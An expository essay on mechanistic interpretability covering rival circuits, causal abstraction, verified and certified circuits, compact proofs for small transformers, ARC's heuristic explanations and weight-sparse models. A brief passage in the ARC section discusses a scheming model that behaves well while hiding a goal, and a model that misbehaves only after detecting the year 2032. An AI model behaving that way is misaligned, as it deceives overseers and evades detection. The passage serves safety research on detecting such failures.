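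The count somewhat overstates the disagreement, because it includes circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection and requires only that a circuit's output be right. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion would reject a circuit that leaves out a second one working in parallel. Méloux and colleagues suggest that such requirements might help, although they found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. They also consider that uniqueness may be unnecessary if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for an engineer, but it means no longer claiming to explain how the network reached its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend that claim, arguing that a network has a single ideal explanation, consisting of its own computations over the representations it has learned, even though many simpler accounts reproduce its behaviour.

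Nobody has shown that GPT-2 contains so many rival circuits, because there are too many possible circuits to test them all. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large networks should explain why.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Searching a network for a given algorithm, as in the second of those experiments, relies on a theory called causal abstraction. Under this theory, an algorithm describes a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines this correspondence as an alignment, which assigns each variable a set of the network's internal values and a function that translates them into values of the variable.

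Suppose the algorithm for the drink prompt has a variable for the repeated name. We replace that variable's value with its value from a second prompt, in which Mary gives the drink. The algorithm then discards "Mary" and outputs "John". We make the matching swap inside the network and check whether its output also switches to "John". Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

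Most researchers allow only linear translations, which treat a variable as a direction in the space of activations, though the theory also permits non-linear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without the linear restriction, any network fits any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations at each layer and that the activations at each layer can lead to every possible output. A powerful enough mapping can then carry out the algorithm itself. It can identify the prompt from the activations, work out the repeated name, and choose new activations that the remaining layers happen to turn into the required answer.

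In practice too, Sutter and colleagues used flexible mappings to reach 100% accuracy on the names task in language models whose weights were still random. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest models in the Pythia family, which cannot do the task even after training. As training went on, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match.

The last result suggests a partial remedy, which is to run the same search on an untrained network and count only how much better it does on the trained one. Probing needed the same control. Restricting the mapping to linear functions also prevents the problem, but Sutter and colleagues point out that networks seem to store some information non-linearly, which a linear search would miss. The problem does not apply directly to the GPT-2 circuit, because Wang and colleagues swapped the outputs of whole heads and did not train a mapping to find them.

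Searching a trained network for an algorithm also requires thinking of the right algorithm first. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation and turns to interchange intervention training, which adjusts the network until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. This makes the test a constraint on training, as in the structural strategy.

### A benchmark that models can recite

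Researchers still use the names task to try out new methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because a single token shows whether the model was right and because the published circuit can be used for comparison. But that circuit is now so familiar that when researchers ask an AI system to find circuits and mark its answer against the published one, the answer may come from the system's training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a reply in which GPT-5 describes the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the steps between them, although it attributes the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. Even without this problem, matching the published circuit would not prove an answer correct, given what Miller and colleagues found about that circuit.

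### Proofs over a range of inputs

All the tests described so far compare a circuit with its network on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to cover the inputs between the samples too. The method has much in common with the one for finding sufficient explanations for additive networks, which Bassan also worked on.

Let G be the whole network and C the circuit, with everything outside C fixed at constant values. The first guarantee is that their outputs differ by at most a tolerance δ for every input z in a region Z:

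|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ

A verifier normally examines one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the original network and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input. The verifier then has to prove that the two outputs stay close.

The second guarantee concerns the replacement values. The input x stays fixed, and the parts outside the circuit may take any values α that they would have for some input in Z:

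|f_C(x | rest = α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ

Here the verifier runs the full network on a second input and uses the activations from that run to replace those outside the circuit. This partly answers Miller and colleagues, because the result no longer depends on one replacement value, though someone still has to choose the range. The method also resembles using causal scrubbing to test the simple hypothesis that nothing outside the circuit matters, except that the verifier proves the result for every swap in the range instead of testing a sample of swaps.

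The third guarantee is about size and comes in four grades. An example adapted from Hadad and colleagues shows how they differ. A network has two inputs, a and b, and six components that each output 0 or 1. Component 1 outputs b. Components 2 and 3 both output a. Components 4 and 5 both output 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1. Component 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1. The identical pairs cancel out, so the network always outputs b. A circuit is faithful if it also always outputs b.

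| Grade | Example | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | All six | At least one component is essential (here 1), but others may be useless (here 6) |
| Locally minimal | 1, 2 and 3 | No single component can go, but 2 and 3 can go together |
| Subset-minimal | 2 and 4 | No group of components can go, but a different circuit may be smaller |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | No faithful circuit is smaller |

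The basic procedure applies the greedy search used for sufficient explanations to components instead of features. Starting with the last layers, it removes a component whenever the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance. In general this does not guarantee a subset-minimal circuit, because adding parts to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as adding component 2 to component 1 does. Hadad and colleagues prove that the procedure does reach a subset-minimal circuit if it checks the first two guarantees together, if the range for replacement values includes the region of inputs, and if any mixture of activations from different inputs could also arise from a single input. The last condition is hard to meet because two neurons that respond to the same edge in a picture will normally be active together, so a mixture in which only one is active may never occur.

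To look for the smallest faithful circuit, they collect groups of components such that every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each group. The size of the smallest set that meets this requirement is therefore a lower limit on the circuit's size. If the verifier also finds that set faithful, it is the smallest circuit. This worked in some of the runs on handwritten digits, but it took thousands of queries per image.

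The experiments used four small vision networks, for photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for the digits and image filters for the others. Hadad and colleagues compared their procedure with the same greedy search using only sampled inputs. The percentages show how many of the circuits from sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region:

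| Network | Components | Size, sampled | Within tolerance, sampled | Time, sampled | Size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

The verified circuits all stayed within the tolerance because the verifier had approved every removal. They were only slightly larger, so a few extra components were enough to meet the tolerance. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages as replacements met the second guarantee, and the verified circuits were again about the same size. But for CIFAR-10, those circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, which is not a small part of the network. The checks on that network also timed out in 31% of cases, which Hadad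 and colleagues left out of the percentages.

A circuit can break the tolerance without changing the answer. In a further test on the digits, Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct class keep half of its lead over the runner-up, and 73% of the sampled circuits passed. Each circuit covered only the surroundings of three images of one class, and for the digits no pixel could change by more than 0.01. A verified circuit for the digit 7 therefore applies only to three particular 7s and images almost identical to them. When pixels could change by up to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held, and the verified ones kept 29 of the 34 neurons on average.

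The proofs also don't establish what the components do. In one case, the verified circuit for a photograph of a bird contained a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. Hadad and colleagues saw from its activations that it responded strongly to the lower part of the picture, where most of the disturbance was, and suggested informally that it might stabilise the signal there. The certificate holds even if they are wrong, because it only concerns the output. The rival circuits that Méloux and colleagues found raise the same problem, since two circuits can give the same outputs as a network throughout a region but suggest different accounts of how it works.

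Nothing like this is yet possible for the GPT-2 circuit. Verifiers struggle with transformers of two or three layers, and GPT-2 small has 12.

### Certificates for changes in the examples

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify a different property, a circuit's stability when the examples used to find it change, and their method does scale to GPT-2. Programs that search for circuits start from a collection of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and can return quite different circuits if a few examples are replaced. Anani and Lorenz had earlier certified saliency maps by adding random noise to images, and here they delete random examples instead. They run the search on 1,000 random selections from the collection, keep a component if it appears in nearly all of the resulting circuits, and exclude it if it appears in hardly any. They label the remaining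 components undecided and leave them out of the final circuit too.

Let p be the probability of deleting each example and τ the share of runs that must agree. The certificate then covers r changes to the collection, where r is the largest whole number with

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

This is because a changed example can affect a run only if that run keeps it. With p = 0.6, 40% of runs keep a given example, so one change can lower a component's share of the runs by at most 40 percentage points. A component that appeared in more than 95% of runs still appears in a majority of them (more than 55%). Two changes could lower its share by 64 points, so the certificate covers only one. After one change, the component is sure to keep its majority but might no longer exceed 95%, in which case a new search would leave it undecided. Covering more changes requires deleting more examples; with p = 0.99,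 the certificate covers 59 changes, but each run keeps only about one example in a hundred.

On the names task in GPT-2, the certified circuit used 12.9% of the connections, compared with 30.0% for the same search without certification, and both got every answer right. The 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times as long as one run because the program can reuse most of the calculations. In an image classifier tested on 100 ImageNet classes, certified circuits kept 34% of the channels and were correct 95% of the time, while uncertified circuits kept 70% and were correct 83% of the time.

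The whole image classifier reached only 78%, so the circuits were more accurate than the network they came from. On ImageNet-A, which contains unusually hard photographs, the network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. This is evidence against the circuits' faithfulness, because a circuit that is right on 94% of pictures when its network is right on 7% must disagree with the network on at least 87%. Anani and colleagues present the result as a success, and it may be useful for building better classifiers. However, high scores are easy to get because the test evaluates each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles.

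The pictures that activate each component raise a similar doubt. For the class "digital watch", the certified components responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the undecided ones responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues treat the wrists as a spurious cue that certification rightly removes. But if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, as the wolf classifier used snow, a faithful explanation has to include them. A stable result also isn't necessarily the right one. If a search method always picked the same one of the 85 circuits in the small logic network, that circuit would be certified, even though the other 84 fit the network's answers just as well.

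## Proving a small transformer's accuracy from an account of how it works

The circuits that Hadad and colleagues verified match their networks only on inputs close to a few chosen images. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) sought a guarantee for every possible input by using an account of how the network works. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input and counting the correct answers. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with far less calculation, just as someone who knows that a table is symmetrical has to check only half of it. The length of the proof can therefore be used to measure how well someone understands the network.

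Gross and colleagues trained networks to read a sequence of whole numbers and output the largest. In the main experiment, each sequence has four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of these inputs. The networks' average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%. Another 604 networks learned the same task with sequences of 5, 10 or 20 numbers.

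### How the network finds the largest number

Each network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head, no feed-forward layer and 8,320 parameters. A matrix E turns each number into a vector of 32 values, and another matrix adds information about its position. Four matrices, Q, K, V and O, make up the attention head. The last matrix, U, turns the final vector into a score for each of the 64 possible answers.

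Multiplying these matrices gives tables that describe nearly everything the network does. Leaving positions aside, there are three, each with 64 rows and 64 columns:

attention = E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ

copying = E V O U

direct = E U

The attention table gives the score that determines how much attention each number gets, given the last number in the sequence. The copying table shows how attending to a number changes each answer's score. The direct table shows what the last number adds to each answer's score without passing through the attention head.

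In the attention table, a number's score depends mainly on its size. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, whichever number comes last. In the sequence 12, 40, 37, 5, the 40 gets about 98% of the attention. If the 37 were a 39, the 40 would get about 77%. In nearly every row of the copying table, the largest entry is for that row's own number, so attending to 40 raises the score of the answer 40 the most. The exceptions are roughly the seven smallest numbers, and only about 0.01% of sequences contain nothing larger. The direct table and the positions have little effect. When Gross and colleagues set the positional part of the attention scores to zero, accuracy hardly changed.

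### A guarantee that does not assume the account

A compact proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain program never overestimates a network's accuracy, whatever the network's weights. The second is a record of running that program on a particular network. The record is far longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

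Because the theorem holds for all weights, the guarantee is true even if the account of the mechanism is false. A false account leads the program to simplify the network in the wrong places, so the accuracy it guarantees is low.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs. One uses brute force, and another gives what they call the cubic proof because its running time grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. The other 100 are shorter, and each combines one of ten ways of limiting errors in the attention table, one of five ways of handling the direct table and one of two ways of adding up the parts.

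The cubic proof sorts sequences by their largest number and their last number. Take those in which 40 is the largest and appears once, and 12 comes last. The 40 can be in any of the first three positions, and the other two can each hold any of the 40 smaller numbers, which makes 3 × 40² = 4,800 sequences. The program handles them in three steps:

1. It calculates the three tables, and two more for the effects of position. It does this only once for the whole proof.
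2. For each smaller number t, it checks the sequence that contains 40, t, t and 12, making the worst possible assumptions about the effects of position. The number t passes if 40 still gets the highest score.
3. It counts as correct every sequence whose two free places hold numbers that passed. If 0 to 36 pass and 37, 38 and 39 fail, that makes 3 × 37² = 4,107 sequences.

Most sequences in the third step contain two different smaller numbers, which the program never checked together, but the theorem covers them. Take the sequence 40, 7, 30, 12 and any wrong answer. Attention forms a weighted average, so if replacing the 7 with a second 30 raises the wrong answer's score relative to 40's, replacing the 30 with a second 7 lowers it, and vice versa. At least one of these replacements therefore doesn't lower the wrong answer's relative score. The program checked both resulting sequences and found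 that 40 scored higher, so 40 also scores higher in the original sequence.

About 179,000 checks of this kind replace 16.8 million runs of the network. The program divides the number of sequences it has certified by the total, which gives an average bound of 95.3%. The networks also get most of the remaining sequences right, but the program cannot prove this.

This proof uses little of the account. It relies on the division into tables, and because positions hardly matter, assuming the worst about them barely lowers the bound. It looks up the attention scores without assuming that they rise with the size of the number, so the bound of 95.3% does not prove that the network finds the largest number by attending to it.

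### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The shorter proofs use more of the account. Since larger numbers get more attention, the program can treat all numbers well below the largest as a single case. For example, if the largest number is 40 and the gap is 3, one check covers every number up to 37. This leaves out the roughly 7% of sequences in which the second-largest number is too close to the largest.

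To save more time, the program finds the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which can make the bound far too low. Suppose one part adds 10 to the right answer's lead if the last number is 5 and nothing if it is 6, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. The program can avoid this by moving the average of the first part into the second before it takes the minimums. This step alone raised the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

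The results for sequences of four numbers were:

| Proof | Operations | Average bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Smaller numbers treated together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving the average | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Attention table simplified | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Attention and direct tables simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Attention errors limited by the cheapest method | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
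| Attention and direct errors limited by the cheapest method | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The figure for brute force looks too high. Judging by the matrix sizes, about 2⁴⁰ operations would be enough, though the cubic proof would still be about 30,000 times shorter. The proofs in the last four rows are no shorter in practice than the one in the third row. Parts of their calculation grow more slowly with the size of the network, but this would matter only for larger networks.

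The benefit of the cubic proof is clearer for longer sequences. With 20 numbers there are more than 10³⁶ possible inputs, and brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average lower bound of 88.4% on accuracy. For sequences of 5 and 10 numbers, the bounds were 94.1% and 91.4%.

### Whether a good proof means a good explanation

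Gross and colleagues report that shorter proofs both need and provide more understanding. They measured understanding by counting the values that each proof has to look up because the account does not supply them. The brute-force proof looks up 64 scores for each of the 16,777,216 inputs, or 2³⁰ values in total. The cubic proof looks up about 2¹⁴, and the shorter ones 2¹² or 2¹³. Some of the correlation between this count and proof length is built in, since looking up more values takes more operations.

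The copying table is better evidence. Gross and colleagues found no way to avoid calculating it in full, and it is also the part whose inner workings they could not explain. Working on the bound also taught them something about the model. Replacing every row of the direct table with the average row barely changed the bound, so they concluded that the direct path hardly depends on the last number. But they acknowledge that none of the proofs led to a qualitatively new insight.

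Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful accounts give tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. Some of the proofs replace the attention table with its single strongest pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number. In the average network, this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next. The bound tended to be tighter when the pattern was more dominant, although the trend was clear for only some of the methods. For the method with the clearest trend, differences in dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. When they pooled all the proofs, the relationship reversed, because the proofs that rely most on understanding the network are also the shortest and simplify it the most.

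These theorems are all about accuracy, and brute force proves a tighter bound on accuracy without any account of how the model works. The evidence for an account is that a short program based on it reaches a high bound. It is reasonable to infer from this that the account is faithful, but the inference is not the formal proof of faithfulness that Rizzo and colleagues found missing.

### Structureless noise

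The main obstacle to shorter proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, meaning small leftovers in the weights that follow no known pattern. Suppose 100 parts of a network each move a score up or down by 0.01, and the right answer leads by 0.5. If the parts are unrelated, their effects mostly cancel out and the total is typically about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for all 100 pushing in the same direction, which gives a total of 1, enough to overturn the answer.

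The problem is worse in the real networks because the attention table is a product of four matrices, so errors also multiply. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix in the network they studied most closely, then multiplied the leftovers together. The result changed the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the leftovers hardly matter. But calculating the 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices in full, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid.

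Methods that need less computation limit the error in each matrix and combine the limits. The combined limits ranged from 5.67 to 2,732. The method used for the last two rows of the table gave a limit of 97, which is as large as the effect of a difference of 14 between two numbers, so a proof using it cannot establish which of two numbers gets more attention unless they are at least 14 apart. The largest number is that far ahead of the others in only about 40% of sequences, so accuracy bounds of around 30% are unsurprising.

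### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. Ruling these out means proving that something has no structure, which mathematicians often cannot do. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, although mathematicians expect it to be true.

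ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which treats the parts as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. The result is a best guess, which ARC calls "defeasible" because a newly discovered connection can change it. Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation for the networks that find the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

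To judge such explanations, ARC uses surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The explanation and the surprise are both measured in bits. An explanation counts as one bit for each yes-or-no fact it reports about the network. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could have produced TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

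| Facts in the explanation | Explanation | Remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also how the AND and OR gates correspond | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Noting this reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes almost as many bits as it saves. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other half, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. In this case the best explanation is also a proof, though ARC does not require explanations to be proofs.

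The method determines when an explanation is detailed enough, which ablation tests leave open. More detail is worth adding only if it removes more surprise than it adds. A list of every input and output leaves nothing unexplained, but it is a poor explanation if a shorter rule accounts for the same outputs.

The drawback is that an unnoticed connection can make an estimate too optimistic, whereas it can only lower a proven bound. There is a mild example in the networks that find the largest number. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftovers in the four matrices with random numbers of the same general size, the error came to about 1.31. The true figure of 1.85 was four standard deviations higher, so the leftovers had some structure, and treating them as unrelated would have underestimated the error. Gross and colleagues suspect that training tolerates more noise for large numbers because,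 when the largest number in a sequence is large, it is usually further ahead of the rest.

Here the mistake would have been harmless. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* describes a more serious case, a model that schemes by behaving well while pursuing a hidden goal. The goal doesn't affect the model's measured performance, so an explanation of that performance may leave it out. In 2026 someone who had returned to ARC replied that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of the questions about its approach.

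A proof of high average accuracy would not exclude such a failure either. A bound of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 sequences on which the network might be wrong, and the dangerous input could be one of them. Excluding it would take a proof about that particular failure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes ARC's work on failures too rare to turn up in random tests, such as a model misbehaving only once it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton argues that examining the model's internals is more promising here than only observing its outputs. The experiments on language models used transformers with one to four layers.

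### Proofs for arithmetic and for rearrangements

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended compact proofs to a transformer with a feed-forward layer. The transformer adds two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent a number as a few waves, cos(ka) and sin(ka), and that the feed-forward layer doubles the frequency of the combined wave. But they had established the doubling only by trying every input, so they could not explain how the layer does it.

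Yip and colleagues found that the layer calculates the area under a curve. For each frequency k and possible answer c, it approximates

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result is largest when c is the correct answer. Each of the 512 neurons contributes a rectangle, whose height is the value of the curve at one point φ and whose width depends on the neuron's weights. For this to work, the phase of a neuron's output has to be twice the phase of its input, and in the trained network it almost exactly was.

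The account makes a proof possible because the curve can change only a little between neighbouring points. A program can therefore use the weights alone to calculate an upper bound on the gap between the rectangles and the true area, without trying all 59² = 3,481 inputs. Yip and colleagues count the account as having some validity if this bound is smaller than the typical size of the area. This is a low bar, since an error of 99% would pass. The bound applies to the output of one layer, not to the accuracy of the network.

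*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used the method to help settle a disagreement between two earlier teams, which had attributed different algorithms to the same kind of network. These networks learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues noticed a symmetry that both teams had missed, which means that a calculation for one pair carries over to the others.

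Their program builds an idealised network that has this symmetry exactly and calculates the correct answer's lead in that network. It then calculates a limit on how much the real network can differ. If the correct answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the difference can reduce the lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. The program ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the earlier accounts alone.

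I find this the most convincing use of compact proofs to test explanations, because it compares rival accounts of the same networks by one standard. It is not decisive, though. The earlier accounts may have failed because Wu and colleagues did not find the right way to turn them into proofs, and more than half of the networks fell short of 95% even with the new account.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build a compact proof "in principle" from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in several layers as combinations of learned features. Each layer's error limit is the previous layer's limit multiplied by the most that the current layer can magnify an error, plus any new error. These limits can grow quickly. If each of ten layers can double an error and adds 0.1 of its own, the final limit is 102.3.

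### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC offers them as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large models completely. The networks ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

The smallest of these has 10 parameters, reads two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. ARC derived this error rate from the weights, with about 40 bits of surprise. ARC believes it more or less understands a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. It has not managed to understand a 432-parameter network that reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out what five of the larger network's 16 neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number before the latest. Most of the others have too many connections to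 separate in this way.

ARC has set the challenge of estimating the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computation. Random testing is hard to beat, since 10,000 random sequences would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says meeting the challenge would be a major breakthrough. It regards its analysis by hand as a warm-up for algorithms that would produce such estimates automatically. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says the main focus of the next six months is techniques for finding explanations and using them to detect misalignment.

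Gross and colleagues could prove bounds for networks with 8,320 parameters, far more than 32, because they did not need to understand everything. They could look up whatever the account left unexplained and accept a looser bound. It also helped that a network with a single attention layer reduces to a few tables. Proofs of bounds and attempts at full understanding have so far succeeded only with very small networks and tasks that have an exact mathematical definition.

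## Transformers trained with most weights at zero

In the networks that find the largest number, small leftover weights with no known pattern made the proofs loose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train language models without such leftovers. They held nearly all the weights at exactly zero, so each unit connects to only a few others.

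### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2 and predict the next token of Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix held 0.9, −0.4, 0.05 and 0.02 and could keep half of its weights, the last two would become zero. A weight set to zero can return, because the next step still adjusts it and may move it far enough from zero to be kept. Training starts with all the weights and gradually lowers the share it keeps, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left. A milder rule keeps about a quarter of the activations at most points in the network.

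Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to look for circuits. Each task is a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable is a set or a string.

A circuit here consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream, the list of numbers that the layers pass along and add to. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. These nodes are much smaller than those in the GPT-2 circuit for names, which are whole attention heads.

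For each task, a pruning program learns which nodes to keep, aiming for both a low task loss and few nodes. It fixes every other node at its average value over the training text. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The program also rescales and shifts the final scores to improve the fit, though Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this is justified in general.

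### How one model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Four of its units do most of the work:

1. A neuron in the first layer is positive for an opening quotation mark of either kind. It acts as a quote detector.
2. A second neuron in that layer is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key, which determines how much attention a token gets. The last token's query is a constant positive number, so attention goes to the opening mark.
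4. The same head uses the type neuron as its value, which is what it copies to the last position. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

To check this account, Gao and colleagues fixed every node outside the circuit at its average, and the circuit still did the task nearly perfectly. Across the tasks, removing only the circuit's nodes from the full network severely harmed performance. They also tested their descriptions of individual nodes by changing activations by hand. Replacing the supposedly constant query with an actual constant across the whole training distribution raised the loss by only 0.000026 per token. One of the circuit's nodes was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, even in ordinary code unrelated to the task. They chose that node as a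 good example and say that others are less clean.

The circuit uses 9 of the four units' 41 edges. Gao and colleagues think this suggests that someone could have found the circuit by following connections, without a task to guide them. They are less hopeful about the circuit that decides whether to close one list or two. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and the simplified account leaves out parts with another 1,217 edges.

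That second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02. If this account is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than an ablation score because the account predicted an error in the unpruned model on inputs outside the task.

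### Smaller circuits and what they cost

At equal task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Gao and colleagues mainly measure size by counting edges, which favours sparse models because a dense model has more edges between the same number of nodes. But the advantage does not depend entirely on counting edges. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes in small models trained on children's stories and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than on the other tasks.

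Keeping fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On an Nvidia H100, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They hope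 instead to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, released in 2020.

### What the constraint leaves open

Weight sparsity limits how many connections a network has but, unlike a concept bottleneck, doesn't determine what the units stand for. If the weight between two units is zero, neither can affect the other directly, and nobody has to test this. But nothing in the training procedure refers to quotation marks. "Quote detector" is a hypothesis that researchers formed by looking at a finished network, and it could be wrong in the same ways as a hypothesis about a dense one. Weight sparsity therefore uses the structural strategy to make trial and error easier. Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that zeroing weights is a straightforward way to ensure that interactions are sparse, but comes at a "terrible cost"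 in training.

Drori's experiments show how an account of a pruned circuit can go wrong. In one, the pruning program had to find a circuit for a nonsense task. After a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to answer "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Choosing which nodes to remove is evidently itself a powerful form of training. There are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, and some of the resulting circuits may do things that the full network never does.

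Even circuits for real tasks differed from the networks they came from. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model but spread its attention evenly in the pruned circuit. The circuit still produced the right answer because the only values left for the head to copy were ones that respond to names. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned circuit.

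The clearest failure involved sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In all the prompts used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore match the pronoun to the first name, which is correct, or choose the pronoun for the gender opposite the second person's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits used the second, incorrect rule and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model was right in 81% of such cases, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

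Drori points out that these results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. They also don't apply directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes in the circuit for choosing "he" or "she". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, they found it much harder to replace supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from random text than with averages.

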